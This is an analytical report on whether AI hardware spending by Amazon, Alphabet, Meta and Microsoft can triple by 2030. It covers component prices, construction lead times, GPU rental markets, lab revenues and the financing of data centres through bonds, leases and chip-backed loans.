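If the other two companies face similar price increases, higher prices account for about $66–96 billion of the four companies' capex in 2026. Their total capex is on course to rise by $314 billion, from $416 billion to $730 billion, so higher prices make up between a fifth and a third of the growth. Without them, capex would grow by 52 to 60 per cent instead of 75 per cent. The estimate leaves out price increases that Amazon had already included in its January plan, and some of Amazon's later increase had other causes.

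Several prices will probably rise again in 2027. Microsoft expects higher memory and storage costs to add to its spending in the first half of the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). NOWnews cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC plans to raise some prices by up to 10 per cent, but TSMC has not confirmed this. Nvidia also plans to charge more.

No company has published a price estimate for all its 2027 capex, so the next table compares three assumptions. It uses a hypothetical total of $1 trillion for the four companies' spending, 37 per cent more than in 2026.

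| Average price increase in 2027 | Part of the $270 billion rise due to price | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 30% |
| 10% | 34% | 25% |
| 15% | 48% | 19% |

TrendForce's forecasts imply a much larger rise of 40 per cent in revenue per AI server, but part of that reflects better machines. If a server costs twice as much but has three times the computing power, the price per unit of computing power has fallen. The 10 per cent case seems a reasonable middle estimate. It would mean that about a third of the growth in 2027 came from higher prices, slightly more than in 2026.

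High memory prices could also fall before 2030. At a gross margin of 86 per cent, memory that sells for $100 costs $14 to make. If competition reduced the margin to TSMC's 68 per cent and costs did not change, the price would fall to about $44, and the hyperscalers would spend less on the same amount of memory.

The 2026 base includes high component prices, which makes the threefold threshold harder to reach than it looks. If the increase in those prices disappeared by 2030 and other prices stayed the same, the companies would have to buy 3.3 to 3.5 times as much as in 2026 to triple their spending. A lasting shortage could help them reach the threshold by keeping prices high, but with much less computing power than people would expect from a larger build-out.

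Some of the growth forecast for 2027 may also be borrowed from later years, because suppliers are asking for advance payments.

### Whether lead times will slow the build-out

Epoch AI argues in its essay on lead times that growth will slow even if no single input runs out. Investors don't know how much revenue a much larger system would bring in, so they prefer to expand in steps and see what users will pay before deciding on the next one. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects need new buildings, then new power plants, and eventually new chip factories.

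If companies expand tenfold at each step and wait for the result before starting the next, a lead time of one year lets them grow tenfold a year. A two-year lead time reduces growth to 3.2-fold a year, and a three-year lead time to 2.2-fold. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. On that basis, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as the trend implied.

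The essay's estimates for large projects compare with actual cases as follows.

| Project | Scale of investment | Estimated lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Colossus: 122 days |
| Very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Hyperion: 4–5 years |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years | – |
| New leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | TSMC's latest Taiwanese factory: under 2 years after its announcement |

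The investment figures are a lab's total spending on computing, not the cost of each building. The TSMC factory is also an easy case, because the company was repeating an existing process and building in a science park where it already operated.

The slowdown has not appeared in capex, which is growing slightly faster in 2026 than in 2025. A likely reason is that companies began each step before seeing the results of the previous one. Nvidia has contracted for parts it will receive years from now, and, according to NOWnews, AMD's chief executive said in October that the company now plans its supply chain three to five years ahead. Overlapping the steps keeps growth high, but companies then commit more money before they know whether the previous step paid off.

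The evidence on computing power fits the argument somewhat better, because growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed since 2023, though the slowdown could have other causes. Epoch AI also acknowledged that lead times might increase by less than it estimated, and that companies could shorten them by spending more or applying for permits early.

Lead times are a weaker reason to doubt a threefold rise in four years than they first appear. Such a rise needs only one threefold step with a lead time of four years, or two steps of about 1.7-fold with lead times of two years each. Companies could wait to see the revenue from their 2026 and 2027 investments and still reach the threshold if they then acted quickly. Lead times are a much stronger reason to doubt that 70 per cent growth will last until 2030.

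### Microsoft's late deliveries

Late deliveries led Microsoft to cut its 2026 forecast in October, although demand for its cloud services was growing faster than before. Asianet Newsable reported in *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short* that the company spent about $5 billion less than planned between July and September. The late capacity came from GPU rental contracts, some of which count as capex because they are finance leases.

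The spending has moved into the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026). Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, grew by 48 per cent in the quarter, up from 43 per cent in the previous quarter. Microsoft also expected to spend more than $50 billion in the final quarter. Given these figures, a delay in supply explains the move much better than a loss of interest in AI does.

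Microsoft has not said why its suppliers were late. Mint mentions power shortages and local opposition to data centres as obstacles for the industry. Neoclouds were also having more trouble borrowing, and a company that cannot raise money delivers late even if chips and power are available. The case shows that a supply problem can reduce capex, but not which input caused the delays.

Delays could still lower the 2026 total. Fitzgerald calculates that Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance, up from $51 billion in the third. Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion, up from $35 billion. If some of this spending slips into 2027, the threshold for 2030 will fall and growth in 2027 will look faster than it was.

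A company can also use construction delays to adjust its plans. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in July that the company could slow its server purchases or change the timing of much of its building work if demand weakened, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results* (2026). About 75 per cent of Microsoft's capital spending between July and September went to short-lived assets, mainly chips, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. Spending more on chips and less on buildings brings in revenue sooner and lets the company cut more of its budget within months.

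## Checking whether AI revenue can pay for the hardware

Even if suppliers can deliver the equipment, the hyperscalers will keep buying more only if it earns more than it costs. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $120 billion a year. The part they spend on computing would cover perhaps two fifths of the yearly cost of the AI equipment that the four hyperscalers have bought since 2023. The rest has to come from other cloud customers, software and advertising, where AI's contribution is hard to measure. Rental prices for accelerators rose for most of the year, which is good evidence that the industry has not yet built too much.

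### Cahn's estimate of the revenue required

David Cahn, an investor at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, publishes the best-known estimate of the revenue that AI hardware must earn. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, he expected Nvidia's GPU sales to reach an annual rate of $50 billion by December. He assumed that each dollar spent on GPUs required another dollar for energy, which brought the cost to $100 billion, and that the companies using the chips needed a 50 per cent margin. Revenue therefore had to be twice the cost, or $200 billion.

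He has repeated the calculation three times. Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* appeared in June 2024, and *AI’s $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) gives the series up to July 2026. The table's chip sales for 2024 to July 2026 are his totals divided by four. The last row applies his method to Nvidia's latest forecast.

| Date | Chip sales per year ($ billion) | Revenue required ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
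| September 2023 | 50 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 840 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 1,500 |
| Update, November 2026 | 449 | about 1,800 |

Nvidia's sales forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 is $130 billion, including about $121 billion from data centres if they keep their 93 per cent share. Because the quarter has fourteen weeks, the yearly rate for data centres is 121 ÷ 14 × 52, or $449 billion. Multiplying the quarter's data-centre sales by four instead would raise the required revenue to $1.9 trillion.

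The $1.8 trillion is the revenue that one year's purchases must earn over their lifetime. If the chips last six years, they need to bring in about $300 billion a year. Commentators often mistake such totals for annual revenue. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026), for example, describes Cahn's $600 billion as annual revenue and compares it with the $50–100 billion the industry was earning. The total equals the annual revenue needed only if companies keep buying at the same rate for the full life of the chips. After six years, they would own six sets of equipment, each needing to earn $300 billion a year.

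Cahn has changed what the first doubling covers. In 2023 it covered energy, in 2024 it covered energy, buildings and generators, and in 2026 it covered everything else in data-centre capex. In the latest version, electricity and staff must therefore be paid for from the 50 per cent margin, which the cloud company and the AI company also share.

The doubling may also be too large for the newest systems. If Nvidia earns $40 billion from a gigawatt that costs $60 billion in total, the right multiplier is 1.5, and the required revenue falls to about $1.35 trillion. But Cahn warns that the method leaves out Google's TPUs and other custom chips, and that expensive memory raises the other costs. He suggests doubling the hyperscalers' capex as a check that avoids both problems. With capex at $730 billion, that gives $1.46 trillion. A range of $1.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion is therefore more defensible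 than any single figure.

### The yearly cost of the equipment

A yearly capital charge is easier to compare with yearly revenue. It is the constant payment that returns an investment over its useful life and also pays investors for the use of their money:

yearly charge = investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return investors require and n is the number of years the asset lasts. At a 10 per cent return, $100 of servers that last six years must earn $23 a year, and $100 of buildings that last twenty years must earn about $12.

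Applying Alphabet's split between equipment and buildings to the four companies' $730 billion of capex in 2026 gives an estimate of how much goes to each. The table uses a 10 per cent return throughout.

| Asset | Investment ($ billion) | Life (years) | Yearly charge ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking (65%) | 475 | 6 | 109 |
| Buildings and power equipment (35%) | 256 | 20 | 30 |
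| Total | 730 | | 139 |
| Total if servers last three years | 730 | | 221 |

The charge leaves out electricity and staff. Electricity would add little to it. The 13 gigawatts that the companies appear to be adding in 2026 would use about 80 terawatt-hours a year at 70 per cent of full capacity, which would cost about $6 billion at an assumed price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

The two methods agree fairly well. Cahn's $1.46 trillion, spread over six years, is $243 billion a year. After the capital charge, about $104 billion of that remains for electricity, staff, the AI companies' other costs and their profits.

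Other estimates differ mainly in how long they assume the assets last. Dubach estimates yearly depreciation at $115–140 billion on $690 billion of capex, because he writes off buildings as quickly as servers. The investor Harris Kupperman treated chips, which become obsolete in a few years, separately from connecting systems, which last about a decade, and buildings, which last longer. According to Futurism's *Cloud Burn*, he estimated that the AI data centres built in 2025 would depreciate by $40 billion a year and bring in only $15–20 billion of revenue.

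A charge on one year's capex is too low for the whole industry, because companies also have to recover earlier spending. If everything the four hyperscalers spent above their 2023 level was for AI, they invested about $925 billion in it from 2024 to 2026. The yearly charge on that sum is about $176 billion, or $280 billion if servers last only three years.

### The dispute over how long chips last

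Hyperscalers extended the period over which they spread the cost of servers from four years to five or six, which raised their reported profits. Amazon has partly reversed the change. At the end of 2024 it took a $920 million charge for retiring some equipment early. It then cut the accounting life of some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, and expected this to lower its 2025 operating income by another $700 million.

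Michael Burry, an investor who foresaw the American mortgage crisis, thinks the hyperscalers' assumptions are still much too generous. According to Dubach, Burry estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 and overstate their earnings by more than 20 per cent. The argument is that Nvidia now releases a new design every year, so owners of older chips have to compete with machines that do far more work for the same money and power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that nobody would take its Hopper chips, even free, once its Blackwell chips were shipping.

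If servers lasted only three years, Burry's figure would now be too low. Depreciation on the servers bought in 2026 alone would be $158 billion a year instead of $79 billion, a difference of $237 billion over three full years. But a longer accounting life only delays part of the cost's effect on a company's profits. It doesn't change how much cash the company has spent.

The best reply to Burry comes from the rental market. Asianet Newsable reported in October 2026 that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had found every GPU model it tracked renting for 9 to 143 per cent more than it would if its value fell evenly over six years. Even the A100, a six-year-old design, cost more to rent than in January. Nvidia reported in November that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Andreessen Horowitz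 invests in AI companies and Nvidia sells the chips, but the figures they reported are market prices rather than forecasts.

High rents for old chips during a shortage are weaker evidence of how long chips will stay useful in 2030, because customers will pay well for an old chip when they cannot get a new one. If electricity becomes the main limit by then, chips could have shorter useful lives than they do now. An owner with a fixed power supply might replace chips that still make money with new ones that would earn more from the same power.

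Shorter server lives would also have two opposite effects on hardware spending. Companies would need more revenue to justify each purchase, but those that stayed in business would have to replace equipment sooner. If servers lasted six years, replacing those bought in 2024 would cost about $157 billion in 2030. If they lasted three years, companies would instead be replacing servers bought in 2027, which would cost about $650 billion if they spent $1 trillion in 2027.

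### What rental prices say about the shortage

An accelerator's rental price is the charge for using it for one hour. Andreessen Horowitz's figures, from the data firm Ornn, show large increases between January and October 2026.

| Chip | Generation | Change in rental price |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | +35% |
| H200 | Hopper | +160% |
| B200 | Blackwell | +120% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Blackwell, for workstations | +65% |

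Rents on old chips normally fall when better ones arrive. In 2026 they rose while suppliers were delivering record numbers of new chips, so demand was growing faster than supply. Nvidia's Colette Kress said in November that rents for the newer B300 chip had risen more than 60 per cent since its launch, and that cloud companies were using all their Nvidia computing capacity.

The first signs of easing came in November, when contract prices for B300 and GB300 systems fell by 10 per cent, according to findings from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. For many contracts it was the first monthly fall the firm had seen. Elon Musk replied that prices were still rising for large blocks of GPUs with fast connections, and falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs where network speed mattered little. Musk's company SpaceX rents out computing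 and wants to rent more, so he knows the market well but has a stake in it.

Forecasters should not mix figures from different rental price indices. In mid-October, completed rentals of H100s from neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, 29 per cent higher, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The first index gives more weight to large rentals, and the second used only 36 listings. A forecaster who took one figure in October and the other in December could mistake the difference between the indices for a large change in price.

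Prices also vary with the provider, the length of the contract, and whether the owner can interrupt the service. In December S&P Global Energy began publishing daily rental prices for four Nvidia chips, with separate figures for interruptible and on-demand service. These benchmarks will make comparisons easier, but they use current neocloud prices, and most rental deals are private, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*. Large AI labs usually sign long contracts, so what they pay can differ greatly from the index.

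Suppose a B200 costs $60,000, including its share of the server, network and building, and its owner rents it out 70 per cent of the time. To recover that cost with a 10 per cent return, the owner needs $2.25 an hour over six years or $3.93 over three, plus running costs. In late November the implied rental price of a B200 was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rent the owner would recover the cost in about a year, so the dispute over how long the chip lasts would hardly matter. If the rent fell by 60 per cent to $3.81, the owner would still earn the 10 per cent return over six years but fall just short of it over three.

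Such a fall is possible because owners of similar chips compete mainly on price. In 2024 Cahn argued that GPU computing was becoming a commodity, and that competition in such industries usually drives prices down to the cost of running the equipment. He also wrote that the shortage of late 2023 had almost disappeared and GPUs were easy to get, but two years later they were scarce again. Rents are therefore a good measure of the current shortage, but they can't reliably predict whether it will last four years.

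### What users pay now

The safest way to measure AI revenue is to count only what the final user pays. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Cloud companies booked much of that spending as their own revenue, so adding lab and cloud revenue would count the same money twice.

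The labs also differ in how they count sales through cloud companies. OpenAI told investors that its September revenue was equivalent to almost $50 billion a year, after earlier indicating nearly $70 billion. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that most of the gap came from an attempt to produce a figure comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners, including the roughly 16 per cent it then pays them, whereas OpenAI leaves such sales out.

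These yearly rates, known as run rates, are one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was about $71 billion at the end of September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion makes $121 billion. If OpenAI counted partner sales the way Anthropic does, the total would be closer to $140 billion. In early 2026, Dubach guessed that the whole industry's AI revenue might reach $80–120 billion for the year.

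Only part of this money pays for hardware. Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its third-quarter revenue on computing. If OpenAI spent the same share, the two labs would pay about $71 billion a year, or 40 per cent of the $176 billion charge on the hyperscalers' AI equipment. The true share is lower because some of the money goes to other cloud providers, such as Oracle and the neoclouds. But some of the equipment is so new that it has barely begun to earn revenue.

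The two labs used only about a sixth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so other cloud and software customers must help pay for the equipment. Cloud revenue is growing fast at Microsoft, and *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth at Alphabet too. But neither these growth rates nor the companies' totals show how much revenue comes from AI customers other than the labs.

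The return on AI hardware is even harder to measure in advertising. Meta and Google use AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and the benefit appears as higher advertising revenue rather than as AI sales. On the assumptions above, Meta's $140 billion of capex in 2026 carries a yearly charge of about $27 billion, so Meta would have to earn that much more each year than it would have without the investment. Outsiders cannot isolate this gain because they cannot compare Meta with the same business running on older systems. The added advertising revenue may already pay for much of Meta's equipment, but the company's total revenue growth does not prove that it does.

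### Two readings of Anthropic's slower growth

Anthropic had revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent, and from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion in dollar terms. Understanding AI (2026) suggests that revenue may still be growing exponentially, but more slowly, or that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be nearing saturation. In the second case, the company could struggle to pay for the roughly $900 billion of purchases it has committed to.

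Anthropic attributes the limit to supply. Its share prospectus describes an environment "where customer demand exceeds available compute". Its purchases support this, because in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at much higher prices than in its long contracts, and it would have had little reason to do that without enough work for the machines. Figures from Financial Express imply that Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter than the roughly $8.9 billion it spent in the first half of the year.

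Other evidence suggests that demand was weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. A company that cannot serve all its customers would normally raise prices, so Anthropic may have cut them because it feared losing customers to cheaper rivals. The cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown, since growth without them would have been 52 per cent.

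Growth slowed more sharply within the quarter than the quarterly figures show. Reuters' sources put the run rate above $65 billion in July, and it was only $71 billion at the end of September. Revenue from other developers, who pay to use Claude's answers to train their own models, may also be less durable than the rest. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how much revenue this brings in.

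October's results make saturation less likely. Anthropic's run rate rose 14 per cent that month, to $81 billion. Three months at that pace would give growth of 48 per cent, about the same as in the third quarter. Investors had cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion (PYMNTS, 2026), and Anthropic passed that level two months early.

One good month is limited evidence, partly because most of Anthropic's customers can quickly change what they spend. Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* (2026) reports that usage-based charges made up 79 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The third quarter most likely reflects both limited computing capacity and stronger price competition, and it doesn't show that people have stopped finding new uses for AI.

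### When cheaper AI raises total spending

When the price of AI falls, revenue grows only if use rises by a larger factor. Kress said in November that the price of a token had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. After a 60 per cent fall, use has to grow 2.5-fold to keep revenue the same. Revenue would rise by 20 per cent if use tripled and fall by 20 per cent if it doubled.

Price elasticity measures how much use changes when price changes. If each 1 per cent fall in price raises use by more than about 1 per cent, a price cut increases total spending. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed something similar with coal, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more of it. Investors in AI hardware often cite his argument, but the outcome he described isn't guaranteed.

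The evidence from the labs is encouraging but inconclusive. Anthropic's figures imply that use of its models, valued at constant prices, grew by 52 per cent in the third quarter while its average price fell by only about 3 per cent. Most of that growth would probably have happened without the price cut, since models improved and more firms adopted them. OpenAI told investors that lower prices for its cheaper models had increased their use, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but greater use alone doesn't show that revenue from those models rose.

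Demand for hardware depends on whether use grows faster than the number of tokens each dollar of equipment can produce. If better software or chips triple that number, use must more than triple before companies need to spend more on equipment. If prices fall only because profit margins shrink, each token still requires as much hardware, so any extra use requires more machines. Token prices probably fell in 2026 because of both efficiency gains and lower margins. Rents rose during the same period, so demand for computing grew faster than efficiency gains and new chips together could supply it.

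Labs' margins shrink when chip rents rise and token prices fall. If a lab's rent per chip rises by 20 per cent while its price per token falls by 60 per cent, it needs three times as many tokens from each chip to keep the same margin. Dubach cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling by a median factor of 50 a year, so threefold gains are plausible. But the same progress lets rivals offer the same quality for less. Dubach thinks equipment may have as little as 18 months to pay for itself before newer systems undercut it.

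### The revenue that a large expansion would need

The table extends the same capital charge to 2030. It again counts capex above the 2023 level as AI investment, includes six years of purchases, and assumes that 58 per cent of what users pay goes to computing. Users include advertisers, whose payments companies do not record as AI revenue.

| Path of the four companies' capex | Yearly charge ($ billion) | Payments required per year ($ billion) |
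|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2026 | 176 | 300 |
| $1.1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030 | 880 | 1,500 |
| $1 trillion in 2027, rising to $2.19 trillion in 2030 | 1,220 | 2,100 |

Even if capex stopped growing after 2027, the companies would keep adding equipment, so the required payments would rise fivefold in four years, or about 50 per cent a year. If capex rose threefold, the payments would have to grow about 62 per cent a year. Revenue growth just fast enough to pay for a plateau in capex would therefore be close to the rate needed for a threefold rise. Weaker growth would leave even a plateau unprofitable.

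Estimates of what users could pay vary widely. According to Dubach, the consultancy Bain calculated that the build-out needed $2 trillion of AI revenue to break even, but that even rapid adoption would produce $1.2 trillion. Dubach also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise output by 1.1–1.6 per cent over ten years, or about $370–530 billion a year for an economy the size of the United States. Acemoglu based this on the small share of tasks that AI could do profitably at earlier prices, and AI has since become much cheaper and more capable.

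AI revenue can also exceed the gain in output, because firms can pay for AI with money they used to spend on wages. The investment bank Needham thinks AI could address a tenth of the world's $56 trillion labour market, or $5.6 trillion. Payments of $2.1 trillion would be less than 4 per cent of the full $56 trillion. That is possible, but the two leading labs' combined revenue run rate in September was about 6 per cent of the $2.1 trillion.

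## Checking who can finance the spending

Users' payments would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60 per cent a year to pay for the hardware, and the companies must buy it before that money arrives. Until recently the hyperscalers could do so with cash from their existing businesses. In 2026 their capital spending caught up with that cash, so further growth depends partly on lenders and shareholders. The four companies could probably borrow enough to triple their spending if their cash flow kept growing at its recent pace, but not if that growth fell to 10 per cent a year. Many neoclouds are already struggling to raise money.

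### When capex overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for capital investment (capex), and free cash flow is what remains afterward. While free cash flow is positive, managers can decide for themselves how much to build. When it turns negative, they have to spend savings, borrow or sell shares. Large companies can keep building this way for years, but their capex then depends on interest rates and investors' confidence, which can change within weeks.

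In June 2026 Epoch AI projected when capex would exceed operating cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capex was growing by about 70 per cent a year and their combined operating cash flow by about 23 per cent, so on those trends capex would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's capex already exceeded its cash flow, and Amazon's was about to. Epoch AI projected that Alphabet would follow around the first quarter of 2027, Meta around the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft around the third quarter of 2028.

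These dates were rough. Starting the cash-flow trend in a different quarter moved the combined crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by about a quarter. Epoch AI also did not model how much cash the new data centres would bring in.

The projection held up well. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' free cash flow over the twelve months to the end of September was $62 billion, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The twelve-month total fell by $88 billion in that quarter, so the quarter's free cash flow was $88 billion lower than a year before. The companies had averaged about $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so together they probably spent about $36 billion more than they generated in the third quarter, even with Oracle excluded.

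Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative two quarters earlier than Epoch AI projected, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier than projected. But a single quarter's figure can be misleading. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall, for example, included a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking TPU systems for sale.

The gap will probably widen in 2027. According to a Reuters analysis cited by The Next Web, the five companies' yearly capex was expected to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but their operating cash flow by only $340 billion. Oracle's capex is the highest relative to operating cash flow, at 174 per cent in its 2026 financial year, up from 47 per cent four years earlier.

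### Bonds and new shares

FactSet (2026), a financial-data company, calculated that the five hyperscalers' new debt rose from 9 per cent of their capital spending in the 2024 financial year to 32 per cent in the twelve months to mid-2026. Their total debt reached about $700 billion.

Much of the new borrowing is in bonds. Goldman Sachs had counted $296 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2026 by early November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. The bank had expected $250 billion for the whole year and now forecasts $440 billion for 2027. The interest premium investors demand on the companies' ten-year bonds rose by about 0.5 percentage points during the year, compared with 0.2 points for strong industrial companies unconnected to AI. But an extra half a percentage point on $440 billion of bonds costs only $2.2 billion a year,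 which would hardly affect a capex budget of $730 billion.

In June Alphabet also priced a share offering of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a listed company. That figure overstates the new money for AI. FactSet reports that $40 billion of it mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards, although this still leaves Alphabet with more cash to invest. The other $44.75 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, is for general purposes such as AI capex. Alphabet never has to repay this money or pay interest on it, so selling shares is safer for the company than borrowing, but existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company.

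### Leases and jointly owned data centres

A hyperscaler can also rent a data centre that someone else pays for. In July, FactSet reported that the five companies had about $820 billion in lease-related commitments that were not yet on their balance sheets. In August, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom* reported a figure of $904 billion for leases that had not yet started.

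Meta combines leasing with part-ownership. Fitzgerald reports that it has agreed to pay 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. Meta's share is about $8 billion, and its partners must find the other $33 billion. Leasing matters for the working question because an ordinary lease adds computing capacity but not capex. If the hyperscalers lease more and build less, their capex could fall short of a threefold rise even if their capacity grows as fast as planned.

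A lease gives the owner less protection if its terms let the tenant leave easily. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg and Semafor, describes a hedge fund that turned down a deal because the tenant could leave if the project ran more than three months late. In September Oracle gave notice that it might postpone payments if a large data centre in New Mexico was delayed. The investment firm KKR avoids remote sites because they would be hard to reuse after the lease ended.

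### Private credit and bank loans

The owners of leased data centres borrow from banks and from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Some lenders turn the loans into securities and sell them. Borrowing became more expensive and more difficult in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae, a Morgan Stanley strategist said yields on the best-rated data-centre bonds had risen from below 5 per cent at the start of the year to about 7 per cent. Bloomberg found that at least 18 data-centre financings for riskier borrowers had yields of 10 per cent or more.

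The amounts fell too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts worldwide AI debt issuance at $113 billion in June and $23 billion in September. Monthly totals depend heavily on a few large deals, so the drop probably exaggerates the underlying change. Issuance of American data-centre securities has been steadier. Korea JoongAng Daily reports a total of $21.9 billion by early November, slightly more than at the same point a year earlier, but issuance in the last three months was down by about 20 per cent.

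Banks are also trying to reduce what they could lose. ING put about $500 million of data-centre loans up for sale, and Barclays bought insurance on its AI loans. In a typical insurance deal, insurers take on 20 to 50 per cent of a loan's risk, and the bank gives up 50 to 70 per cent of what it expected to earn on the insured part. But some banks are selling AI debt in order to lend more, according to a Semafor report that Nadig cites in *AI Risk Is 'Moving Somewhere Harder to See'*.

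Lending in Asia changed direction within weeks. *Banks chase risky chip loans as Asia's $8.2 trn AI buildout*, by Chuang and Liu, described banks becoming more comfortable with chip loans. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reported that by late November lenders had paused billions of dollars of loans after new American restrictions on chips. Most of the affected projects serve Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Because the obstacle is legal, the pause is weak evidence about demand for AI or the hyperscalers' own access to money.

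### Loans secured on chips

In a chip loan, the borrower pledges its AI chips as collateral, and the lender can take them if the borrower stops paying. But nobody knows what a chip will be worth in several years. Nvidia argues that its best chips can earn revenue for up to ten years, while some lenders count on only three or four, according to Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*. 9fin explains that a CoreWeave loan attracted investors partly because the company had to repay it in full over its term, so they did not have to rely on the chips' resale value.

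Shorter loans and higher interest rates raise the rent a borrower has to charge. The yearly payment on $100 of chips rises from $23 at 10 per cent interest over six years to $35 at 15 per cent over four. The 15 per cent rate is a severe case, close to the yield investors demanded on some CoreWeave bonds in November, according to CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade*. For a $60,000 B200, the required rent would rise from $2.25 to $3.43 an hour, before running costs.

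*The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut its prices for the newest Blackwell chips by as much as 35 per cent. A cut of that size from the market rate of about $9.50 would still leave the rent well above $3.43. Lenders therefore have little reason to worry about current rents, but they face the risk that rents will collapse before the borrower repays the loan.

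Lenders can also protect themselves by financing a smaller share of the price. A neocloud with $10 billion of its own can buy $50 billion worth of chips if lenders cover 80 per cent of the cost, but only $20 billion worth if they cover 50 per cent. A cut in this share can therefore reduce purchases far more than a rise in interest rates does.

Many chip loans depend more on a strong customer than on the chips. Mint reports that lenders who provided $8.5 billion to CoreWeave relied heavily on payments Meta had contracted to make. Waters describes a similar $4.5 billion loan, also tied to a Meta contract, that banks were arranging for CoreWeave in late November. CoreWeave's own bonds yielded about 18 per cent at the time.

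Without such a customer, lenders may have to run the machines themselves. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal that gives lenders the right to take over xAI's Colossus data centre and rent out its 200,000 GPUs. About 9 per cent of such GPUs fail each year, and keeping the rest productive takes skilled staff who might leave after a default. The lenders would also probably be looking for tenants when rents were low, since low rents are a likely cause of default.

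Some investors have decided not to finance chips. Infobae reports that the head of Ares Management, a large private lender, said the firm would not make chip loans because he did not know how to judge the chips' loss of value. But borrowers with other income can still arrange large deals. Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened* reports that SpaceX, which also earns money from rockets and satellites, secured $40 billion of debt to buy Nvidia GPUs.

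### What suppliers guarantee

When lenders hesitate, the chip supplier can promise to cover some of their losses. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Of this, $105 billion supports a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. The guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

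Nvidia has also signed $32 billion of agreements that guarantee neoclouds a minimum rental income and give Nvidia a share of anything above that. It owns stakes in several of the companies that buy its chips.

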